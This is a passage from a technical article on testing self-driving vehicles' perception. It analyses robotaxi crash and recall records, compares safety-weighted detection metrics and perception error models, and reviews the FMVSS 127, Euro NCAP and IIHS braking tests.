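The car was travelling at about 72 km/h and needed roughly 53 m to react and stop. It first detected the woman at twice that distance, so it would have passed a test of detection distance.

The failure came in the step from tracking to prediction. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them it could not calculate a velocity, so it treated her as standing still. When a class lasted long enough for the software to calculate a velocity, it assumed she would travel along the traffic lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber had designed it to assume no destination for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could still project a path from their observed movement.

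The software predicted a collision 1.2 s before impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After that second, it was designed to brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash. Uber relied on the human operator for such emergencies, but the operator had been watching a television show on a phone.

Uber also capped the build-up of braking at 5 m/s³, so the car needs 1.4 s to reach its maximum deceleration of 7 m/s². A tester who puts 7 m/s² into the stopping formula without allowing for this build-up would underestimate the required distance by about 14 m at this speed.

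NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the changes Uber made after the crash. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, no longer held back the brakes, and braked even when braking could only reduce the impact. Uber also raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, to 20 m/s³, and left the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched on. When Uber ran the crash recording through the new software, the system recognized the pedestrian at about 88 m and began to brake more than 4 s before the original impact. The old software had detected something at 110 m, so the improvement came from classifying her and predicting her path correctly.

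A tester can look for the same fault in a recording of an ordinary pedestrian crossing the road. The tester overwrites the pedestrian's class every few frames with "vehicle", "other" or "bicycle", then passes the result to the prediction stage. The person's movement has not changed, so the predicted path should still cross the road. Tests in which the car approaches people pushing prams, shopping trolleys and loaded bicycles can then show how often the detector changes the class on its own.

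### A bending bus and a pickup towed backwards

In March 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car first detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one completely, and the bus slowed down. The software kept treating the hidden front section as moving forward and predicted that the rear section would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report.

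The rear section was in view the whole time, and the filing contains no report of difficulty detecting it. But the car wrongly forecast its movement, relying on the front section, which was no longer visible. A test should therefore compare the predicted speed of the visible section with its measured speed. In the test, the bus pulls out, bends until its rear hides its front, and brakes. Cruise says the bus braked within a few seconds of the front disappearing, so the tester should vary that interval from, say, half a second to ten seconds. Trams and cars towing caravans can replace the bus in some runs.

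Cruise updated all 300 affected systems two days after the crash. A software release on 12 January, 70 days before the crash, had introduced the fault. A car that passed this test in December could have failed it in February, which is a good reason to repeat such tests on every release.

Prediction also failed on 11 December 2023, when a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight in the shared turning lane in the middle of the road. The pickup's wheels were turned, so it travelled at a steady angle to the tow truck and stuck out into the lane to the right. The Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and its front left struck the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

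Waymo attributes both collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's future motion and mentions no failure to detect it, so the cars would have passed a test of detection alone. Distance was probably not the problem either, since the cars hit the pickup at low relative speed. A car at 60 km/h behind a vehicle moving at a steady 40 km/h needs a gap of only about 8 m to react and slow to 40 km/h. The test also has to check the predicted path, including whether it covers the part of the lane that the pickup occupies.

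Waymo described encounters with such a combination of vehicles as exceptionally rare. The second collision is little evidence against this, because both cars met the same pickup. It is better evidence of how likely a car is to fail in such an encounter. The first collision can't be used to estimate that failure rate, because the case is known as a result of that failure, but the second car was something like a fresh trial. If the software failed in only one of ten such encounters, a second failure had a one-in-ten chance. The failure rate was probably much higher than that, unless other Waymo cars had passed the pickup safely. Risk depends on how likely cars are to hit the object when they meet it, as well as on how rare those encounters are.

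How often a fleet meets a rare arrangement also depends on the fleet's size. The recall covered 444 vehicles. By November 2026 Waymo had 4,488, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If each vehicle drives as much as before, an arrangement the fleet used to meet once a year now turns up about ten times a year. Waymo did respond quickly to the fault, and began updating its cars nine days after the collisions.

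### A pole that counted as harmless

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car in Phoenix was on its way to collect a passenger when it pulled over in an alley and hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. The poles there stood level with the road, as The Robot Report described, and not behind a kerb. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions for such a collision, all of which had to hold:

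1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score, apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

The system must have detected the pole to score it, but it misjudged the pole. The map also lacked the edge that would have made up for the mistake. Waymo corrected both problems in 672 vehicles by 6 June.

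The 2024 post *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* helps explain how testing could have missed this. It argues that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that pulling over exposed the fault. Four conditions that can each be present or absent give 16 combinations, and only one of them leads to a crash. A tester who tries a normal alley and then each condition on its own covers five of the 16 and misses the one that does.

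Another question in the post is how a low damage score for utility poles remained after reviews, simulation and road tests. A tester with access to the software can check for such scores without driving, by listing the scores it gives to poles, bollards, hydrants and tree trunks in existing recordings and looking for any solid object with a low one. The tester can then focus the pullover test on those objects, with the map edge removed and nothing else nearby.

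Waymo had more trouble with chains and gates than with poles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with them between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo blames either the way its system detected the barriers or the way it responded, but doesn't say which applied to which collision. A tester who drives towards a chain across an entrance should therefore log the detection and the response separately. The last collision happened while Waymo was still installing the new software, so the filing doesn't show whether an updated car can still hit a chain.

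### Smoke, closed lanes and emergency scenes

Recent recalls involve whole scenes more often than single objects. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire crew. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and later reversed under remote guidance. Fire crews put out traffic cones only afterwards. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) says the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox released an update to all 105 vehicles on 15 July.

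Smoke has no edges to draw a box around, so recall and IoU are of little use. A tester can instead check whether the vehicle's speed suits the visible distance. If smoke cuts visibility to 30 m, a car on a dry road should drive no faster than 50 km/h, and slower if people may be walking in the smoke. The test runs should include scenes without cones, since the Zoox car encountered such a scene.

In a letter to developers dated 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described a pattern of driverless vehicles entering active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. The agency wrote, "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases,'" and called the failure to handle them a functional insufficiency. It summoned developers to explain their solutions.

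The letter contains no counts or rates, and Zoox found no other event like the one in June. Both positions can be right, because 105 vehicles will encounter few burning buildings, while an industry with thousands of vehicles in large cities will encounter emergency scenes often. The regulator's view is the better guide for a test plan, because a city fire service works on the same streets as the robotaxis every day, and flashing lights can make even an ordinary parked car harder to detect.

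Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six vehicles that drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April, and seven that drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo attributes the incidents to failing to recognize the zone, putting too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. The distinction matters to testers because a better cone detector would not help if the system already detects the cones but steers between them to avoid something else.

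Waymo updated its software in June and returned to freeways on 25 June. Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. None of the 11 caused a collision or an injury. One Waymo vehicle used the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and issued a second recall. At the end of November, Waymo's only remedy was to stay off freeways.

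A recall filed at the same time concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash behind it, on 8 May 2026. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The car would have passed a test that ended when it stopped, so the test needs to continue by blocking the car's view of the officer and checking that the car stays stopped.

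Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a similar gap between detection and response. The company reports that on faster roads, its vehicles could detect a lane too flooded to cross, slow down, and still fail to stop.

### From one crash to a family of tests

Each of these crashes happened at one angle, one speed and one time of day. To find out whether a remedy works more widely, a tester can proceed as follows:

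1. Write down the conditions that the record gives for the failure, and the stage that failed.
2. Recreate the crash and run the old software on it. If the old software copes, the test has not captured the fault.
3. Run the new software on the same case.
4. Vary the angle, distance, speed and light, and hide the object for part of the approach.
5. Keep some of the variations from the developer until the software is final.
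6. Add harmless versions, such as a pickup towed straight in the next lane, to check that the remedy has not made the vehicle brake for nothing.

The second step usually requires the developer's cooperation, since outsiders can't install an old release. Without that cooperation, the tester can still run the family on the current software but can't be sure the recreated case is hard enough.

For the pickup towed backwards, the variations might look like this:

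| What to vary | Settings |
|---|---|
| Angle between the pickup and the tow truck | 0°, 10°, 20°, 30°, 45° |
| Speeds of the test vehicle and the tow truck | 50 and 0 km/h, 50 and 30 km/h, 70 and 30 km/h, 100 and 50 km/h |
| Distance at which the pickup comes into view | 30 m, 60 m, 120 m |
| Light | Daylight, low sun, night with the tow truck's lights flashing |

The settings leave the vehicle just enough room to avoid a collision, since a run in which no vehicle could avoid one would not test the software. The speed difference is at most 50 km/h, which a car on a dry road can eliminate by braking within 30 m if the tow truck holds its speed.

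There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 3, or 180, combinations, and a simulator can run all of them. On a test track, 20 well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings at least once, such as a 45° angle with low sun. But the utility pole failure required four conditions at once and the bus failure required three, and 20 runs could easily miss a fault of that kind. It makes sense to run all 180 combinations in simulation first, then stage the worst cases on the track along with the 20 runs.

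A family of tests needs to include both higher and lower speeds, because one that only adds speed would miss faults that arise only at low speed. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, which followed a collision in Las Vegas in April 2025, describes overconfident predictions of another vehicle's behaviour at speeds above 40 mph. A month later, Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) described a fault that arises only at low speed, when the vehicle can lose track of a person right beside it.

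The angle of approach can change which parts of an object are visible. In the incident that led NHTSA to investigate how Waymo's cars handle school buses, the car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus and passed in front of it. US school buses carry their stop arm on the left, so the bus probably hid the arm from the car. A test in which the car always approaches from behind would never produce this view.

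The school bus incidents also show why passing the original test case is not enough. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus, or began to, and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, and most of the violations it was examining came after Waymo had reported the remedy as installed. The closed-lane incidents also continued after a software update, with 11 more after the one in June. The later events may have had different causes from the earlier ones, and a test limited to the earlier events can't detect new causes.

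Uber's replay of the Tempe recording has this weakness too. It shows only that the new software would have coped with that woman on that road that night. The developers already knew the recording when they wrote the new software, so the replay was not an independent test. A replay also loses its value once the new software brakes, because the recorded images no longer match what the car's sensors would have recorded. To test the rest of the approach, the tester needs a simulator or a test track.

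### What crash records leave out

Crash records contain almost nothing about near misses. If the woman in Tempe had crossed a few seconds later, the Uber car might have passed in front of her. The software would still have changed its classification repeatedly, but no investigator would have heard of it. The same fault may have occurred many times before without causing a crash. If a type of object never appears in the records, systems may handle it well, or they may have missed it so far without consequences.

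The records also lack the miles driven, so they can't show whether a remedy reduced the rate of failure. Waymo reported 13 construction-zone events in April and May and 11 closed-lane events in October and November. The rate fell 15% if Waymo drove the same number of freeway miles in both periods, fell 72% if it drove three times as many in the second, and rose 69% if it drove half as many. Recall counts are also hard to compare between companies, because a company with more recalls may have worse software, drive more, or report more readily.

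Crash and recall reporting is patchy. The insurers' research group IIHS (2026) notes that a standing order from NHTSA is the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. Companies write their own recall filings, and Waymo left the cause of the defect blank in its filings on the pickup, the pole and the chains. The filings on the bus, the pickup and the pole also omit the distance at which the car first detected the object. Of the robotaxi and test-car cases, only the Uber crash has a second-by-second record.

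Developers hold much of the missing information. A tester can ask them for records of every time the vehicle braked hard, a remote operator stepped in, or the system reclassified an object several times while it was near the planned path, along with the miles driven on each type of road. Uber's fleet records, for example, include 37 crashes and incidents from the 18 months before the Tempe crash. Other drivers caused most of them, but in one, a test car hit a bent bollard leaning into its lane.

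## Judging which detection errors lead to danger

Suppose a test set contains 50 cars and 50 trucks. Detector A misses five of the cars, all parked at the kerb 80 m ahead. Detector B misses five of the trucks, all stopped in the vehicle's own lane 40 m ahead. Neither detector raises a false alarm, so each has an AP of 90% for one class and 100% for the other, and both have an mAP of 95%. A vehicle using detector A drives past the parked cars. At 60 km/h, a vehicle needs 40 m to react and stop on a dry road, so one using detector B can't stop in time and hits the truck unless it can steer round it.

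Real test sets can hide similar differences. Yang and Peng (2024), in *PLoc*, relabelled the pedestrians in a Chinese street dataset by whether they were on the road. All ten detectors they tested scored lower for pedestrians on the road, and the best reached an mAP of 6.6% for that group and 12.0% for the others. Part of the gap may come from detectors confusing the two labels.

Separate results for each distance and image zone would show such differences, but they produce dozens of numbers. Several research groups have instead proposed scores that count dangerous errors more heavily.

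### Weighting by distance and collision course

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, assume that the vehicle and the object both hold their speed and direction. They calculate the current distance between the two, the closest distance at which they will pass, and the time until then. Each quantity gets a score:

score = 1 − (quantity ÷ limit)², or 0 beyond the limit

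The three scores combine into one weight:

weight = 1 − (1 − distance score) × (1 − closest-pass score) × (1 − time score)

One of their illustrations uses limits of 30 m for distance, 20 m for the closest pass and 8 s for time. The stopped truck is on a direct collision course, so its closest-pass score and weight are both 1. The parked car, with its centre 3 m to the side of the vehicle's path, scores 0 for distance, 0.98 for the closest pass and 0.64 for time. Its weight is 0.99, so the two errors count almost equally under these limits. The tightest limits they tried for the closest pass and time, 5 m and 2 s, lower the car's weight to 0.64.

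The weights then replace simple counts:

weighted recall = weights of found objects ÷ weights of all real objects

weighted precision = weights of found objects ÷ weights of all detections

In weighted recall, the weights in the numerator are based on the position and speed the detector estimated, and those in the denominator on the true values, so a wrong estimate can inflate the score. Suppose two objects each have a true weight of 0.5. If the detector misses one and places the other so close that its estimated weight is 1, weighted recall is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5), or 100%, despite the miss. Testers should use the true weights in both the numerator and the denominator.

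Ceccarelli and Montecchi applied the method to nine car detectors on nuScenes, two using cameras and seven using lidar. They tried 1,500 combinations of limits. The weighted AP ranked the detectors differently from ordinary AP in 567 combinations when a detection had to lie within 0.5 m of the real car's centre, and in 1,425 when it could be up to 4 m away. The table shows five of the detectors with a match limit of 2 m, using one of the combinations that changed the ranking most.

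| Detector | Sensor | AP | Rank | Weighted AP | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REG1.6 | Lidar | 87.4% | 1 | 88.37% | 4 |
| SSNREG | Lidar | 87.2% | 2 | 89.12% | 1 |
| REG400 | Lidar | 87.0% | 3 | 88.39% | 2 |
| REGSEC | Lidar | 86.3% | 4 | 88.38% | 3 |
| PGD | Camera | 70.3% | 8 | 73.82% | 8 |

REG1.6 drops from first to fourth, but only 0.02 points separate second place from fourth. In this example, weighting mainly reorders detectors that were already nearly equal.

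### Weighting by a computed safety distance

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, describe a method they first presented in 2020. It predicts the movement of the vehicle and of every real object over slightly more than the vehicle's braking time. A missed object counts as critical if it comes within a safety distance taken from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for safe gaps between road users. The score is then:

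safety score = detection quality × collision factor × time factor

Detection quality combines misses, false alarms and how well the bounding boxes fit. The collision factor depends on the worst crash that a critical miss could cause. It ranges from 0.9 for almost no effect to 0 for a probable death. The time factor falls as the system takes longer to detect an object that has entered the safety distance.

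In an example based on KITTI, a detector finds five of nine objects with no false alarms. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 56%, but one of the missed objects is a cyclist on a collision course, so the safety score is 0.

Using a safety distance can also give a detector with low recall a high safety score. In a simulated rural scene with only two other road users, a detector called RRC had a recall of 14% but a safety score of 0.79, which the researchers class as "very good". The object it mostly missed was too far away to count toward the score.

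Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, argue that the collision and time factors largely measure the same thing, and that the safety-distance test works poorly in dangerous situations. They replace the fixed boundary with a gradual one:

criticality = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 × (time to collision − 2.5 s)))

This gives 0.99 at 1 s, 0.50 at 2.5 s and 0.01 at 4 s. A similar curve, centred on 4.5 m, covers the closest distance at which the two will pass, and the higher value counts. Each missed object's weight is its criticality times a severity from 0 to 1, which the researchers derive from crash statistics. The worst miss counts 16 times and the next worst 4 times:

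object safety score = 1 − (16 × worst weight + 4 × next weight + other weights) ÷ (the same sum with criticality alone)

Suppose a detector misses a car with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.8, and finds two others with a criticality of 0.5 each. If found objects have a severity of zero, the score is 1 − 12.8 ÷ 18.5, or 0.31, while ordinary recall is 67%.

In one of the researchers' scenes, a vehicle approaches a junction and does not detect a car coming from the left. Over 28 frames, the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the two get closer. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), stays between 0.76 and 0.93. In this score, the car counts as one missed object in every frame, however close it is.

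Across 159 crash scenarios, the mean F1 score was 0.974 and the mean object safety score was 0.697, with a minimum of 0.019. The detections came from a statistical sensor model, so the results show how the score behaves but don't measure any real detector. EPSM combines the object score with one for lane detection. A tester should report the two separately, because a low combined score may come entirely from errors in locating lane lines.

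### Weighting by braking and steering effort

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express each error as the manoeuvre it would demand. For an object moving at constant speed:

braking demand = closing speed² ÷ (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time))

For a miss, the method records the highest braking demand while the miss lasts. For a false alarm, it multiplies the average braking demand by the duration to get a "false speed reduction". In one example, a phantom object appears 20 to 25 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at about 8 m/s and lasts for 19 s. The braking demand never exceeds 1.6 m/s², but the false speed reduction reaches 7.2 m/s.

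A separate figure covers steering:

steering demand = 2 × sideways distance still needed ÷ (time to collision − reaction time)²

The table applies these formulas and the earlier weights to the two misses from the start of the section. The vehicle travels at 60 km/h and has a reaction time of 0.3 s, the figure Kaul and colleagues use.

| Measure | Parked car, 80 m | Stopped truck, 40 m |
|---|---|---|
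| Ceccarelli and Montecchi, limits of 30 m, 20 m and 8 s | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Ceccarelli and Montecchi, limits of 25 m, 5 m and 2 s | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| EPSM criticality | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Braking demand | 1.9 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| Steering demand | 0 | 1.2 m/s² |

Only the effort measures clearly separate the two errors. The steering demand separates them best because the vehicle already has room to pass the parked car. The braking demand depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. With the 1 s delay used for the required detection distances, the braking demand for the truck is 6.0 m/s² instead of 4.0 m/s².

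Kaul and colleagues tested three combinations of detector and tracker on nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The table gives their results for cars on nuScenes, where each miss or false alarm is one object followed over time.

| System | Missed cars | Sum of peak braking demands | False cars | Sum of false speed reductions |
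|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 7,550 m/s² | 36,239 | 60,242 m/s |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 8,247 m/s² | 40,172 | 39,955 m/s |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 9,766 m/s² | 3,440 | 4,723 m/s |

AB3DMOT produces fewer false cars than CenterPoint, but its false cars last longer and would cause more needless braking. On Argoverse 2, their order reverses. BEVFusion has by far the fewest false alarms and the most misses. All three ran only at a confidence threshold of 0.1, so a different threshold could change these comparisons.

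The false speed reduction is useful for ranking errors, but it doesn't predict how much a car would actually slow down. Its highest value on nuScenes is 200 m/s (720 km/h), which is more than any road car's top speed.

The braking demand also does not account for whether the object is in the vehicle's path. Before scoring an error, the method checks whether the two vehicles could touch within 5 s if either braked, accelerated or swerved moderately. This check keeps 98% of misses. About 90% of the missed nuScenes cars with a critical braking demand were off the vehicle's path, typically by more than 20 m. A stricter check, which projects one path for each vehicle, keeps only 2% of misses but can wrongly exclude a car that is about to turn. Neither check uses a map of the lanes. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the measures to find errors worth examining, not to certify a vehicle.

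### Testing errors in a driving simulator

All of these weights estimate how a vehicle would respond to an error. A perception error model lets testers observe the response in simulation. It takes the true list of objects from the simulator, removes or shifts some of them as often as a real perception system would miss or misplace them, and passes the altered list to the planner. The simulator doesn't need to render camera images or lidar points.

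Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, built such models for Apollo, the open-source driving software from Baidu, in four steps:

1. They ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes recordings with the front camera alone, with lidar alone, and with camera, lidar and radar together.
2. They matched its output to the labelled objects and recorded each miss and each error in distance and bearing.
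3. They divided the area around the vehicle into 30-degree sectors and 10 m rings, and each of these cells into four levels of visibility. For each combination they estimated the typical position error and the chance of detecting an object, given whether the system had detected it a moment before.
4. They smoothed the estimates between neighbouring cells, because some cells contained few objects.

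They then ran Apollo's planner 500 times with each model in each of three simulated scenarios. *PEM* reports how often the self-driving vehicle came within 1 m of the pedestrian or the other vehicle, which the researchers consider as serious as a collision.

| Scenario | Camera | Lidar | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
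| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar model did, but it failed because its position errors were so large that the planner did not predict the collision. Comparing recall alone would not have revealed this problem. The camera model did better with both hazards present than with the pedestrian alone, because the planner drove more slowly.

The error model has to vary with distance and direction because a single average miss rate would remove too many nearby objects and too few distant ones. It also has to reproduce how long misses last. Suppose two detectors run at ten frames a second and each miss an object in 10% of frames. If the first detector's misses are independent from one frame to the next, about one miss in 10,000 lasts five frames or more. If each missed frame in the second has a 90% chance of being followed by another, 66%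 of misses last that long, and the average miss lasts 1 s.

Such gaps can delay braking and lead to collisions. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports simulated highway runs in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from the perception output for more than 0.4 s. Collisions followed in 27.3% of runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, and braking began 0.6 s late on average. The nuScenes labels are 0.5 s apart, so a model built from them can miss gaps of this length.

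The effect of an error also depends on which object it concerns. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of a vehicle crossing a junction without traffic lights, with other cars approaching from the left. Missed cars multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2 and phantom cars by 2.2. Across both types, errors about the first car multiplied the odds by 6.1, while errors about the third reduced the odds to about a quarter. Shifting every car's bearing by 25 degrees multiplied the odds by 7.2 in one direction and had no clear effect in the other. These results come from one junction and one planner, but they show that an error's size alone is a poor predictor of its danger.

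Error models also have limits. Piazzoni and colleagues' version produces no false alarms, covers only weather that appears in the recordings, and has not been checked against a physical vehicle. It also describes mostly ordinary traffic. Out to 100 m, its grid has 480 combinations of cell and visibility, each with seven parameters, and no tester will have enough examples of overturned trucks to estimate them all. A practical substitute is to take the model for upright trucks and make misses more frequent and longer, by the difference measured in matched pairs. The tester can then vary that difference to find when collisions begin.

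### What weighting can hide

Every weight depends on an assumption about how road users will behave. Ceccarelli and Montecchi's method sets the closest-pass and time scores to zero for a car travelling at exactly the same velocity as the test vehicle. With a distance limit of 20 m, missing such a car 25 m ahead carries no penalty. At 100 km/h, that car is 0.9 s ahead and may brake at any moment.

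Weighting can also discount distant misses that would matter at a higher speed. RRC's 79% in the rural scene would mislead anyone planning to drive faster than the simulated vehicle. For a pedestrian at normal walking speed, EPSM assigns full criticality within a circle of 5 to 6 m. A pedestrian standing in the lane 20 m ahead is outside that circle, although a car at 50 km/h needs 30 m to stop.

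A developer can choose settings that favour its product. For example, the maker of SSNREG could choose from 1,500 combinations of limits and honestly publish one that ranks SSNREG first. The choice of scale also changes the verbal grade, since a score of 0.5 is "good" on Volk and colleagues' scale but "bad" on EPSM's.

Reporting unweighted results alongside the weighted ones makes these choices visible. Suppose a system finds 99% of objects by weight but only 80% by count. If the unweighted results by distance show that nearly all the misses lie beyond 60 m, the system may suit city streets at 50 km/h, but a buyer can see that it doesn't detect objects reliably out to the 92 m required at 100 km/h. A distance measure such as PCD serves the same purpose.

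The tester should also set the weights and limits before running the test, and publish a list of all misses with each object's type, distance, bearing and speed. Anyone who disagrees with the weights can then recalculate the score. Any miss of an object in the vehicle's path within the required detection distance deserves individual review, whatever its weight.

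## What official tests and safety standards require

Official tests fix the objects, speeds and pass marks in advance, so a developer can't choose settings that favour its own product. Most test automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes an ordinary car when the driver doesn't react in time. Standards and laws for self-driving systems cover a wider range of hazards but let the developer set most of the numbers.

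### Objects, speeds and angles in three braking tests

The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, applies to vehicles of up to 4,536 kg. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* gives its current text. Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars in Europe, describes its tests in *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). The insurers' group IIHS outlines the set-up of its own test in *Front crash prevention*.

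The last column of the table gives the distance to the object when the measured part of the run begins. For IIHS, it gives the shortest distance at which the warning still counts as timely. The distances follow from the times and speeds in each test.

| Test | Object | Test vehicle's speed | Direction and position | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 | Stopped car | 10–100 km/h | From behind, centred | 139 m at 100 km/h |
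| FMVSS 127 | Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–100 km/h | From behind, centred | 111 m at 100 km/h |
| FMVSS 127 | Braking car | 50 or 80 km/h | From behind, centred | 12–40 m |
| FMVSS 127 | Adult or child | 10–65 km/h | Crossing, standing or walking ahead | 67 m at the top speed |
| Euro NCAP | Stopped car or motorcycle | 10–80 km/h | From behind, centred or offset | 89 m at 80 km/h |
| Euro NCAP | Slower car | 30–130 km/h | From behind, centred or offset | 67 m at 130 km/h |
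| Euro NCAP | Braking car or motorcycle | 30–130 km/h | From behind, centred or offset | 36 m at 130 km/h |
| Euro NCAP | Crossing car or motorcycle | 20–80 km/h | At right angles, from either side | 69 m with both at 50 km/h |
| Euro NCAP | Oncoming car or motorcycle | 10–100 km/h | Head-on (cars only), or while turning across its path | Varies |
| Euro NCAP | Adult, child or cyclist | 10–80 km/h | Crossing, moving ahead, or while turning | 83 m behind a walking adult at 80 km/h |
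| IIHS | Stopped car or motorcycle | 50–70 km/h | From behind, centred or offset | 41 m at 70 km/h |
| IIHS | Stopped trailer, warning only | 50–70 km/h | From behind, centred | 41 m at 70 km/h |

All of these objects are ordinary. The IIHS trailer is a real box trailer, but the car approaches it from behind. No test includes an overturned truck, lost cargo or the side of a trailer, which Teslas hit in both Florida crashes. FMVSS 127 defines AEB as braking for "vehicles, objects, and road users", but the only loose object in its tests is a steel plate that the car must not brake for. Streetsblog NYC's *Four Things to Know About the Historic Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2024) points out that the rule also leaves out cyclists, motorcyclists and wheelchair users.

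The tests require little detection range. Assuming the same delay and deceleration as for the required detection distances, a car travelling at 80 km/h needs to detect a stopped car about 63 m ahead to brake for it without the driver. Above 80 km/h, the FMVSS 127 tests with a stopped or slower car simulate help from the driver, with test equipment pressing the brake pedal about a second after the warning. The rule requires AEB to work at up to 145 km/h, but none of its tests exceeds 100 km/h. Euro NCAP's runs at 130 km/h don't test long-range detection, because the car ahead is either moving at 70 km/h or only 36 m away when it starts to brake. A system could do well in all three programmes without detecting anything 156 m away, the detection distance a car needs at 100 km/h on a wet road.

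Only Euro NCAP tests crossing vehicles. Its speed combinations put the crossing vehicle at bearings from about 14° to 76°, which covers most collision courses at an ordinary junction. In the basic version, parked vehicles hide the crossing vehicle at first.

FMVSS 127 also keeps test conditions easy by excluding rain, fog, smoke and driving towards a low sun. It includes pedestrian tests in near darkness, but tests with other cars only in daylight.

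To test for false alarms, the rule requires a car to drive at 80 km/h over the steel plate and, in a second run, between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. Neither run may pass under a bridge. However, Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truck drivers who commented on a planned rule for heavy vehicles named the shadow of an overpass as one cause of false braking.

No manufacturer has to comply with FMVSS 127 yet. The deadline for most is September 2029, and on 24 November 2026 the regulator proposed moving it to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that 2025 models struggled in preliminary tests to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. Carmakers have also challenged the rule in court. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that they consider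 avoiding contact from 62 mph (100 km/h) unrealistic. If cars still fail these tests with ordinary targets, testers have little reason to assume that the same cars would brake for an overturned truck.

### How Euro NCAP checks a manufacturer's predictions

Euro NCAP tests only some combinations of speed and position. The manufacturer predicts a result for every combination, in most cases without having to provide supporting evidence. Euro NCAP then picks three to five combinations at random from the basic version of each scenario and two from an extended version, and the laboratory runs them. If a result falls short of the prediction, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and both must pass.

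The protocol adds "robustness layers", complications such as a different target speed or an obstruction. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) also lists roadside clutter and glare. For layers that affect perception, the manufacturer supplies evidence from real driving that its system still detects and classifies objects. Of the 60 points for frontal collisions, 48 are for the basic scenarios, six for the extended ones and six for the robustness layers, so a car that fails every robustness layer can still score 90% of those points.

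The protocol also has a "Corner Cases" category, which covers ordinary scenarios, not unusual objects. These scenarios would be too fast or too dangerous for the test equipment, and include all head-on collisions and any crossing vehicle above 60 km/h. The manufacturer provides simulation or track data for a random selection of them.

### IIHS results for motorcycles and trailers

The original IIHS test used a car target at 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h). By the end of 2022, every vehicle IIHS tested was earning the top rating, and the group dropped the test.

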